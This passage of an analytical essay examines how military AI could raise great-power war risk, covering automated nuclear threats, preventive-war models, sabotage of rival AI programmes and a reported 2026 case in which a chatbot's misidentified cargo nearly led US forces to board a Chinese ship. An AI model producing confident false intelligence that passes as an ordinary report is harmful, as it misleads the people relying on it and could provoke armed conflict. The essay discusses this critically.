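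The danger may be greatest when a technology is new. Horowitz expects people to trust AI too much at first, then too little, and eventually to understand what it can do. A government that automated its nuclear forces while trust was too high might give machines tasks they couldn't handle.

He acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet, and the known cases fit his argument only roughly. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia and has worried about their survival, but it agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Russia has one of the world's two largest arsenals and has made no such commitment. However, a public promise is weak evidence of how a country's secret systems work.

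It is also unclear how quickly nuclear forces are adopting AI. Arms Control Today described the great powers as racing to do so. But Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to its use in planning, intelligence and office work, although some nuclear work continues, for example on protecting command systems from hackers.

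If Horowitz is right, an AI system that finds a rival's nuclear weapons could endanger the country that built it. The rival might respond by automating its forces, and both countries would then face a higher risk of accidental war.

### Automated nuclear threats

A government might also automate its weapons to win a crisis. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was meant to ensure retaliation after an attack, but *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that a country could use automation to deter others from opposing its own aggression. It might invade a neighbour and announce that a computer would launch nuclear weapons if anyone intervened. Other states might doubt that a leader would carry out such a suicidal threat, but fear of retaliation would not stop a computer.

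In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested how people in Britain would react to a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European NATO countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence have confirmed that the system is on.

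In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of two versions of a scenario, one with an automated system and one in which Putin would decide. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of a nuclear attack if NATO intervened an average of 12.3 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental nuclear launch more than 13 points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed intervening, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read that Putin would decide.

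The researchers repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 people, leaving out a sentence that said a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on support for intervention was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament received both versions in random order. The MPs were about nine points less likely to support intervening against the automated system. But they put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 percent in both versions, and they did not think automation made an accident significantly more likely.

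It is therefore unclear why the MPs were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Together, the results show that automation might make nuclear threats more effective, but not that it reliably makes them more believable.

A real threat might also work less well than the one in the experiment. The participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, but real leaders might suspect a bluff or a hidden off switch. Leaders would also have other options, such as secretly sending weapons to Estonia or trying to sabotage the system. An automated threat could make a first strike more tempting if the enemy thought the strike could disable the system before it launched anything.

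Automated nuclear threats may also provoke a longer-term backlash. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), found that these threats made the British public more supportive of military spending than vague threats that didn't mention nuclear weapons. But the published study found no such difference between automated threats and equally explicit ones that left the decision to Putin, so most of the backlash may come from making a nuclear threat at all.

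### Making it safer to wait

A country can reduce a rival's temptation to attack first by spreading out its forces. Suppose B had kept its 10,000 drones at hundreds of small sites, so that A's surprise attack destroyed only 500 instead of 3,000. By the square law, A's swarm would then be only about 11 percent stronger than B's, instead of twice as strong.

Dispersal also makes suspicion less dangerous. If it raised the loss from attacking a waiting rival from 10 to 30 and reduced the loss from waiting and being attacked from 100 to 85, the threshold in the mutual-fear game would rise from 25 to 67 percent. The best time to disperse is before a crisis. Suddenly moving missiles and drones out of their bases during a crisis might protect them, but the other side could mistake this for preparation for an attack.

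A government whose forces can survive an attack has more time to decide whether to retaliate. It could first require confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, or a call to the enemy's leaders. That rule would be hard to keep if its weapons might be destroyed within ten minutes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends preserving time for verification and deliberation before irreversible actions. A ship's defences may still have to shoot at incoming drones within seconds, but an attack on the base that launched them can usually wait for a human decision.

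Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Governments would share information about their autonomous systems and tell each other about accidents. He thinks the original agreement made accidental conflict slightly less likely and that a new one would work best in peacetime. During a crisis, a government that had just lost a ship might not believe a software fault was the cause.

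Keeping humans in control of nuclear launches would remove the most dangerous form of automation. The United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to this. Outsiders can't easily check whether a country is keeping its promise, because they can't see how much authority its software has. But an automated threat works only if the government announces it, and a government that has promised to keep humans in control can't announce one without openly breaking that promise.

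Horowitz expects countries that fear for their second-strike capability to be least willing to accept such limits. The United States could therefore persuade them more easily if it did not appear to be preparing to destroy their nuclear weapons.

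## Attacking now for fear of a rival's future power

A state can have a reason to start a war even if it is sure its rival is not about to attack. Suppose Chinese leaders believe the United States will have an unbeatable drone force in three years. They might prefer a war now, which they have some chance of winning, to decades of giving way to American demands. This is the most serious objection to the claim that a military revolution does not by itself make great-power war more likely, because it applies even if both governments are rational, cautious and well informed.

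### A promise the rising state can't keep

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even if each side knows everything about the other. The rising state faces a commitment problem because both sides can see in advance that, once it is stronger, it will gain by breaking any promise of restraint.

Slantchev gives a simple two-period version. Two states divide a territory that is worth 1 in each period, and the winner of a war keeps all of it from then on. The declining state would win a war now with probability H and a war later with a lower probability, L. A war now costs the declining state c, and a war later costs the rising state r.

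By fighting now, the declining state gets 2H − c on average. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it in the first period is the whole territory, which is worth 1. In the second period the rising state could get 1 − L − r by fighting and will accept nothing less, so the declining state gets at most L + r. It therefore does better to fight now if

2H − c > 1 + L + r

If K stands for the combined cost, c + r, this becomes

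2H − L − K > 1

| Case | H | L | K | 2H − L − K | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, cheap war | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | War |
| Large shift, costlier war | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Peace |
| Smaller shift, cheap war | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Peace |
| Largest possible shift, very costly war | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Peace |

In the first case, suppose c and r are both 0.05. The declining state can expect 1.35 from fighting now and at most 1.25 from waiting, so it fights. Yet both sides would prefer a deal that gave the declining state the whole territory now and 0.4 of it later. The declining state would get a total of 1.4, and the rising state would get 0.6, which is more than the 0.55 it can expect from a war now. But the rising state could get 0.75 by fighting in the second period, so it would break the deal and leave its rival with 0.25.

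As Fearon pointed out in 1995, the declining state in this model fears the peace terms it will have to accept, not a later attack by its rival.

Two periods may understate the danger, because leaders often look further ahead. If there are N later periods instead of one, the same reasoning gives

H + N(H − L) − K > 1

With only one later period, a state that has an even chance of winning today never attacks, because 2H is 1. With five later periods and a fall in its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2, it attacks if K is below 1. In Powell's version, the periods never end, and war destroys a fixed share of everything the two sides are dividing. If war destroys 20 percent and leaders care almost as much about the future as about the present, a state fights if its chance of winning will fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no fall is large enough to make the state fight.

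People behave roughly as the theory predicts when they play such games for money. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran a two-stage bargaining experiment in which the rising player's chance of winning increased between the stages. They found fewer preventive wars when the increase was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding promise. Communication and repeated play also made preventive wars less common. This is more encouraging than the theory, though players in a laboratory have little to lose.

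Better information may not prevent this kind of war. In models where one side does not know the other's costs, learning more makes war less likely, but Powell uses the 1930s to show that it can also make war more likely. British leaders did not know at first how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly sure of his aims and increasingly ready to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no "way of accommodating him".

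Powell also thinks disputes over indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. Two states that can't share a throne or a holy city could draw lots for it, with each having the same chance of winning as it would in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. They don't, because the loser of the draw would have no reason to accept the result.

### What nuclear weapons change

The largest possible shift takes a state from certain victory to certain defeat. Then 2H − L is 2, and the condition fails whenever K is 1 or more. So no shift in power, however sudden, can make a preventive war worthwhile if its combined cost is at least the value of the territory in one period. With N later periods, K must be at least N to guarantee this, because the declining state has more to lose by waiting.

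Nuclear retaliation easily meets that standard in most disputes, so the sceptics have a good answer to the objection as long as the declining state expects both sides to remain able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The answer is weaker if the rising state may later be able to carry out a disarming strike. K includes the rising state's cost of fighting later, and such a strike would remove most of it. Suppose nuclear war would cost each side 0.6, so that K is 1.2 and no shift in power can cause war. If AI would later let the rising state destroy its rival's missiles and cut its own cost to 0.05, K falls to 0.65. A declining state whose chance of winning was about to fall from 0.9 to 0.05 would then fight, because that drop of 0.85 is larger than K.

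The stakes also change, because a country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may think its independence is at risk. K measures the losses from war relative to the value of what the states are fighting over, so the loss of several cities produces a much smaller K when national survival is at stake than when the dispute is over an island. If the rising state can retaliate today, attacking it is still extremely dangerous, and most governments would probably look for new ways to hide their missiles first. But this is the case in which the third premise, that nuclear retaliation survives, has to hold in the future as well as now.

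A government might also expect a preventive attack to stop far short of nuclear war. Suppose it would lose 100 in a nuclear war but sees only a one-in-1,000 chance that sabotaging a data centre would lead to one. The expected loss is 0.1, no more than in the first row of the table. Nuclear weapons may therefore deter a preventive invasion but not a preventive cyberattack, although a cyberattack also achieves less.

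### When catching up makes war more likely

If rivals catch up, as the sceptics' second premise holds, a monopoly on new weapons is less valuable. But a state that expects to lose its monopoly soon has more reason to fight while it still has one.

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, worked out when that reason is strong enough. In their model, A has a new weapon and B is trying to get it. Each year B succeeds with probability λ. A would win a war with probability p while it alone has the weapon, and with a lower probability, p′, once both do. A war costs A an amount a and B an amount b in every year from then on. B can offer A the entire territory to keep the peace, but only until it gets the weapon itself, when it will demand a larger share. A attacks if

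p − a + Tλ(p − p′) > 1 + Tλ(a + b)

T is the value today of receiving 1 in every later year. If A values each year at 95 percent of the year before, T is 19. In the table, the two sides split the cost of war equally.

| A's chance of winning alone | Chance once both have the weapon | Combined yearly cost | A attacks if B's yearly chance of catching up is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 16% |
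| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A never attacks |

In the first row, A would tolerate a rival that it expected to catch up in ten years, on average, but would attack one that it expected to catch up in three. In the last row, losing the monopoly would harm A no more than the war would, so A stays at peace even if B is certain to catch up next year. The last row is the most relevant to nuclear powers, unless the new weapon weakens nuclear retaliation.

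Very fast catch-up can remove the danger of a preventive attack again. Bas and Coe assume that A can attack before B has its next chance to get the weapon. But a real government might need six months to prepare for war. If its monopoly lasts only three months, as in the earlier drone example, its rival will have the weapon before the government is ready to attack.

B's chance of success usually grows as its programme advances. Bas and Coe find that A may then prefer to put off the losses of war until B is close to succeeding. B might get lucky and succeed before A attacks, so the absence of war is weak evidence that A was content to let B catch up.

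They also find that a state may attack when neither side has the weapon. Suppose A and B are evenly matched. A has a 10 percent chance of getting the weapon each year, B has a 40 percent chance, and whichever gets it first would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war. A therefore expects its chance of winning to fall by nine percentage points in the next year. With the same costs as in the first row, A attacks at once if it thinks that whoever gets the weapon first will start a war to protect its monopoly, but it may wait if it thinks the monopoly would end peacefully.

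If the two states were equally likely to get the weapon first, the expected shift in power would be zero and this motive for war would disappear. Bas and Coe add that uncertainty about which technology comes next makes such a war less likely. Both points support the sceptics while the United States and China remain close in AI and nobody knows which military use will matter most.

Bas and Coe's clearest example of war over a spreading weapon is the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. Māori tribes that had recently obtained muskets from European traders tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. They argue that the armed tribes did this partly to stop their rivals from getting muskets too. The victims could not threaten anything comparable to nuclear retaliation.

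### What each side can see

In Bas and Coe's model, B gets the weapon by chance, but real governments decide whether to build weapons, and they may decide not to if a rival threatens to attack. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, found that the threat of preventive war keeps the peace when this decision is perfectly visible, because it deters the rising state from arming. If that state can arm in secret, it may hope to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

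Secrecy can also delay a war, according to Bas and Coe. If A can watch every step of B's programme, it knows when B is about to succeed and has the strongest reason to attack then. If A can only guess, no particular moment seems urgent. B therefore has a reason to hide rapid progress, but if its progress is slow, it may gain by letting inspectors in to prove it. Refusing inspections would then look suspicious.

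The two models reach different conclusions about secrecy because they assume that different things are secret. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival doesn't know whether there is a programme, while in Bas and Coe's it knows about the programme but not how far it has got. Everyone knows that the United States and China are developing advanced AI, which resembles Bas and Coe's case. But a government could hide whether it was using AI to locate submarines, which resembles Debs and Monteiro's. Openness about AI is therefore most likely to keep the peace if it comes early enough for governments to decide against the most threatening projects. If a project is nearly finished, the rival might only learn from openness when to strike.

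### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have several times attacked the nuclear programmes of rivals that had no nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and, in 2007, a reactor that Syria was building. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States joined by bombing Iranian enrichment sites. The United States went to war with Iran again in early 2026.

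Governments have been much more careful with rivals that already had nuclear weapons than with those that did not. No state has tried to destroy another's nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's small arsenal during a border conflict in 1969, but held back. The United States has repeatedly threatened nuclear-armed North Korea but has not bombed its nuclear sites.

This is the pattern we would expect if fear of nuclear retaliation prevents preventive war, but the cases differ in other ways too. Iraq, Syria and Iran were all militarily weaker than their attackers. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it, so fear of nuclear retaliation by the target can't explain every case of restraint.

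The attacks also show that a limited strike may not end a threat for long. After 1981 Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret, and the bombing of 2025 did not prevent another war with Iran within a year. Bas and Coe note that a state choosing between a limited attack and a full war has to consider that it may need to repeat the limited attack. An AI programme could be even harder to stop than a nuclear one, because bombing a reactor destroys years of construction, while a company that loses a data centre may still have copies of its models elsewhere.

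If the United States or China bombed the other's data centres, it would be attacking a nuclear power's homeland, which governments have mostly avoided. Ukraine's open attack on Russian bombers did not bring a nuclear response, though nobody could have been sure of that beforehand. Secret sabotage would be more like the Stuxnet attack on Iran, which did not start a war.

### Which state would attack over AI

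Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to AGI, which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They considered three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely. They thought a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. They reached the same conclusion in their revised report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

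The two-period condition suggests one reason for this difference. If a state with a monopoly had a 90 percent chance of winning now and a 50 percent chance after its rival caught up, it would fight if K was below 0.3. A state that was evenly matched today would never fight, however badly it expected to do later. But with more periods it may fight, so the difference depends partly on how far ahead leaders look.

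Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the report's four main variables: how power is expected to shift, how well different preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders consider conflict with the rival inevitable. According to the report, the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for the first state to adopt it. If they also believe they could stop the rival without a general war, they "might roll the iron dice".

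Each of those expectations is open to doubt. Slow adoption gives the state that is behind more time to catch up and less reason to think this year is its last chance. A lead that grew because AI was speeding up AI research would have the opposite effect.

A state that is behind may also gain from the leader's success. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to steal or copy the research and put it to better use. Attacking American laboratories would destroy what China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

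### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists want to use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. In 2025 the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. They argue that the threat of sabotage by rivals would deter any great power from seeking a monopoly on the most powerful AI. To keep this arrangement stable, they recommend making clear which actions would bring which responses, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see what happens inside them.

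The proposal resembles the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a visible threat deters a visible programme. In both, deterrence is less reliable if a state can hide what it is doing. A government that can't tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one must either sabotage many harmless projects or risk missing a dangerous one.

Sabotage might also have to continue for years. Suppose each operation delays a rival's project by six months and has a 2 percent chance of leading to war. Delaying the project by five years would take ten operations, with a total risk of war of about 18 percent. MAIM would avoid most of this risk if the threat alone were enough, but the rival would have to believe that the saboteur would attack repeatedly.

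The threat may also be less convincing against the United States than against a country with a smaller AI industry. Mueller observes that the American industry is so large and varied that a few small strikes would not cripple it. Deliberately making it vulnerable to reassure rivals would be physically and politically hard, because private companies own most of it.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but rejects the idea that great powers should threaten to attack each other to control AI. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. The two approaches conflict because MAIM deters only if sabotaging a data centre would work, and resilience is meant to make such sabotage fail.

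### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller describes three broad ways to avert a preventive attack on AI. A state can make an attack likely to fail, make the consequences too severe for the attacker, or make peace more attractive. The attacks he considers include bombing data centres, cutting their power, corrupting models, sabotaging chip factories, and assassinating, threatening or bribing researchers.

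To make an attack fail, a state can hide and harden important sites, build spare ones, and avoid any single point of failure in the programme. It has to pay for this whether or not anyone attacks, and protecting nine sites may achieve little if the rival can attack the tenth. Cheap attacks are also hard to deter this way. A missile strike with a 1 percent chance of success is probably not worth launching, but a cyberattack with the same chance may be if it costs almost nothing and nobody can trace it.

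Threats of retaliation deter large attacks better than small ones. The United States would know who had bombed its data centres and would probably respond, but it might never learn who had corrupted a model during training. The threat of retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a state that is losing the AI race, because that state could welcome an exchange in which both sides lose a laboratory. Threats of harsher retaliation are harder to believe. Mueller notes that a government could make them more believable by putting valuable sites near civilians, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate. This would endanger many people to protect computers, and it is the opposite of what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend.

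The third group is reassurance and rewards, such as joint research or sharing the benefits of AI. In the two-period condition, these would raise what the declining state expects to get from waiting. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that chose a disastrous war because it was desperate to avoid the alternative. He thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly.

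These approaches can conflict. A state can't make its AI both as safe as possible from attack and vulnerable enough to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion but also improve its ability to attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that help in one way without doing harm in another, such as better methods of tracing cyberattacks. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, although companies that need investors have an incentive to exaggerate.

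Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the defensive approach further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI weapons, whether or not it wins the race. A country that can survive its rival's success has less need to prevent that success. In the condition, these measures raise L, the declining state's chance of winning later. With H at 0.7 and K at 0.1, raising L from 0.2 to 0.3 is enough to avoid war.

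### Bargaining over power itself

The rising state could produce the same result by agreeing to limit its own growth. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, argued that the usual models leave out this possibility. In his model, two states negotiate over both territory and the weapons that determine their chances of winning, and shifts in power never cause war, however large or rapid. Giving up weapons is more credible than promising not to use them later, because a state can't use weapons it doesn't have.

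States sometimes bargain in this way. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962, and in 1987 it agreed with the United States to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Chadefaux also mentions that France pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the German border on July 30, 1914. The two countries were at war within days, so a concession has to address the shift that the other side fears. Chadefaux finds that such bargains can fail because of domestic politics or third countries, or because one side cares more about the future than the other.

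AI makes these agreements difficult to design. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors would have to see secrets that neither side wants to reveal. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks, but one who examined a leading AI model might learn about both the country's economy and its armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe would prefer leading states and companies to agree on standards that keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. An agreement might also limit the weapons that AI controls, since governments could perhaps count drones or launchers more easily than inspect software.

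### Making restraint believable

If the leading state keeps its AI, it has to convince its rival that it won't abuse the technology. *Demonstrating Restraint* explains why the usual methods of reassurance may fail. Governments often show that they are serious by spending money they can't get back. But suppose an aggressive state could gain 100 by dominating its rival once it had overwhelming power, while a peaceful state values avoiding a preventive war at 10. Both would find a gesture that costs 9 worthwhile, and the aggressive state would gain more from it, so the rival can't tell from the gesture which kind of state it faces.

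A better method is to attach a penalty to breaking the promise. The United States could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, but a state with overwhelming power might not care about its reputation. The United States could also hand over assets that it would get back only if it kept the promise. In the example, these assets would have to be worth more than 100. According to the paper, such arrangements are more promising in principle but have little precedent.

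The leading state could instead try to build AI systems that refuse to help it dominate other states. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would also need to know the leading state had no secret model without the restriction. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons.

Intentions can change too. A rival might believe the current American president and still worry about the next one, or worry that overwhelming power would make the current one more ambitious. Regular diplomacy can help by providing fresh evidence of intentions, but private assurances are easy to give insincerely.

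Even so, partial reassurance may be enough, because the rival isn't certain that it faces disaster. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30 percent chance that AI can give any state overwhelming power, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get that power first, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would use it to end China's independence. The overall danger is 6 percent. If American restraint cut the chance of such use to 20 percent, the danger would fall to 3 percent, and a preventive war would be harder to justify. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that if the rival expects to catch up, a promise of restraint may have to hold only until then, so the rival's confidence in its own progress can help keep the peace.

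## Wars from false beliefs and faulty intelligence

Secure nuclear weapons, rivals that catch up and the risks of attacking restrain a government only if it knows about them. If a disarming strike is worthwhile only with a 99 percent chance of success, and the real chance is 60 percent, a president whose advisers estimate 99.5 percent has a reason to attack. Leaders can also be wrong about the future. In the two-period example, a declining state attacked because its chance of winning would fall from 0.7 to 0.2. If that chance would really fall only to 0.6, the state would do better to wait, but it would still attack if its leaders believed the chance would fall to 0.2.

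Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes a gap between strategic reality and strategic perception. False beliefs can also prevent wars. If a disarming strike were possible but no leader trusted the plan, nobody would try it.

In the bargaining model, disagreement about the odds of winning can prevent two states from reaching a deal, but they can still reach one if they share the same mistaken estimate. If states A and B both think that drone swarms give A an 80 percent chance of winning, when the real chance is 50 percent, B makes concessions it didn't need to make and there is no war. A shared mistake about the future is more dangerous, because if both sides wrongly believe that A will be unbeatable in three years, B has a reason to fight now.

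### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps worries that governments will make such mistakes in the years before AGI arrives. She uses AGI to mean a system that can reason, learn and plan autonomously across many kinds of problem, and she assumes it is 15 to 30 years away.

Kreps builds on Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state that tries to protect itself makes others feel less safe because they can't tell whether its preparations are defensive. She thinks AI makes the dilemma worse because rivals can't count it the way they count missiles. The important progress is in data, code and private computing clusters, and much of this belongs to companies whose plans may differ from their government's.

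She therefore thinks a fast race could be safer than a slow one, provided governments can follow each other's progress. Test results, public descriptions of new models, and signs of how much computing power and energy a laboratory uses might be enough for this, so governments would not have to publish their code or admit inspectors.

Brundage thinks the speed of the race would cause crises, because companies that fear falling behind cut corners on safety and security. He notes that outside testers now get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Armed forces that adopted hastily built systems would be exposed to those systems' flaws,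 and a rival could steal a poorly guarded model.

Brundage and Kreps also disagree about how long the uncertain period will last. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the period Kreps worries about will be short even if nobody tries to shorten it.

If uncertainty creates a 1 percent chance of war each year, the chance of war over 20 years is about 18 percent. Shortening the period of uncertainty to ten years would reduce that to just under 10 percent, but if haste doubled the yearly risk, the total would again be about 18 percent. Kreps's advice therefore lowers the total risk only if a faster race less than doubles the yearly risk.

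Her main historical example doesn't clearly favour speed. Between 1945 and 1962, she writes, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, before the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis, and even after both sides had the bomb, neither knew what the other would do with it.

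Kreps's argument is stronger on openness than on speed. But she grants that revealing its progress while a rival hides its own may put a state at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. A close race gives both sides more reason to hide what they have. And as the models of preventive war showed, a government that can see its rival is about to win also knows when to attack.

### Hopes of a quick victory

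Governments can be wrong about their own strength as well as their rivals'. Michael O'Hanlon argues in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that aggressors often have a theory of how they will win quickly and easily, and that it often depends on a new technology they think they have mastered before their enemy. He worries that AI will encourage such theories because it can speed up the fighting and attacks on command systems. Governments might believe they could eliminate the enemy's leadership in the first hours of a war.

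In 1914 Germany expected its railways and arms industry to help it defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. It lost after four years and 10 million deaths. In 1941 Hitler, who had conquered France in weeks, sent soldiers deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. The United States expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong. In 2003 the Bush administration hoped precision weapons would make the invasion of Iraq a "cakewalk". O'Hanlon thinks Vladimir Putin made a similar mistake in 2022, perhaps because he had taken Crimea so easily in 2014.

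Technology is more to blame in some of these cases than in others. Hitler and Putin had each won an easy victory before, which may have misled them more than any weapon did. In Iraq the weapons worked about as well as their supporters had hoped, and the Americans overthrew Saddam Hussein quickly. The Americans' worst mistake was misjudging what would happen afterwards. All of O'Hanlon's examples are wars, so they can't show how often governments with impressive new weapons stayed at peace.

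Attackers would tend to be overconfident even if governments in general were not. Suppose several governments each have an even chance of winning a war, but their generals' estimates range from 30 to 70 percent. If a government attacks only when its generals estimate at least a 65 percent chance of winning, every government that attacks has overestimated its chances. A new weapon worsens this by making the estimates vary more.

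Rival governments can disagree about an untested weapon even if neither has any secrets. Both can study how a familiar weapon performed in past wars, but with a new one they have to rely more on their own assumptions. Suppose country A will beat country B with probability 0.9 if A's new drone swarm works and 0.4 if it doesn't. A's generals, who chose the swarm, put the probability that it works at 0.8, while B's generals put it at 0.3. A therefore estimates its chance of winning at 0.8, and B estimates A's chance at 0.55. If fighting would lose each side 0.1 of the value of what they are disputing, no deal is acceptable to both, because the gap of 0.25 between their estimates is larger than their combined loss of 0.2.

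Suppose both governments then watch a similar swarm succeed in a smaller war, and that such a success is four times as likely if the design works as if it doesn't. A's estimate rises to 0.87 and B's to 0.72. The difference shrinks to about 0.15, so a deal is possible. The war in Ukraine may similarly reduce the risk of a great-power war over cheap drones, because every general staff can see what the drones do. Disagreements about large autonomous swarms may remain, because the war has tested them much less.

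### The report about a Chinese ship

A single false report can also bring two countries closer to war. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) describes how the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, after a report circulated among American forces that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

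An analyst at Special Operations Command had written the intelligence report with the help of AI. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's account, the analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for intelligence reports, and sent the report out.

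CNN's four anonymous sources all described plans to intercept the ship, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two said that armed Americans were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that the analyst had used AI, found the chatbot's mistake, and called off the operation.

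One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

If the sources are right, the United States came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false report. In one source's opinion, the report "almost started a war." CNN wrote only that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked escalating into armed conflict. The operation stopped before the Americans boarded the ship. If they had boarded it, armed conflict would still have required China to respond with force, and a war would have required both governments to keep fighting even after Washington discovered its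 mistake.

A similar mistake in 1993 did not lead to war. The United States wrongly accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia. The inspectors found no such chemicals. Intelligence agencies can make this kind of error without chatbots. But the 2026 plan was more dangerous, because it involved an armed boarding during a war and China is now much stronger.

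AI may have done as much harm by formatting the report as by misidentifying the cargo, because officers who might have questioned a chatbot's answer received what looked like an ordinary intelligence report. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) adds that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking the systems' output. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to adopt AI faster. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to its use.

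Officials did find the error, which can be read as a success for human oversight, but they found it very late, and more AI-written reports could leave them less time to check each one. Suppose AI leads to 20 such false reports in a decade, officials catch 95 percent of them in time, and each mistaken operation has a 2 percent chance of starting a war. The chance that at least one operation goes ahead is then 64 percent, but the chance of war over the decade is only about 2 percent. If officials caught only 80 percent of the errors, the chance of war would be about 8 percent.

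Faulty reports could do even more harm in a nuclear crisis. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches doesn't remove this danger, because those humans may be acting on information from AI. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information behind their decisions. It recommends that governments examine the conventional sensors and intelligence systems that feed into those decisions, as well as the nuclear command system itself.

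### Simulated nuclear crises

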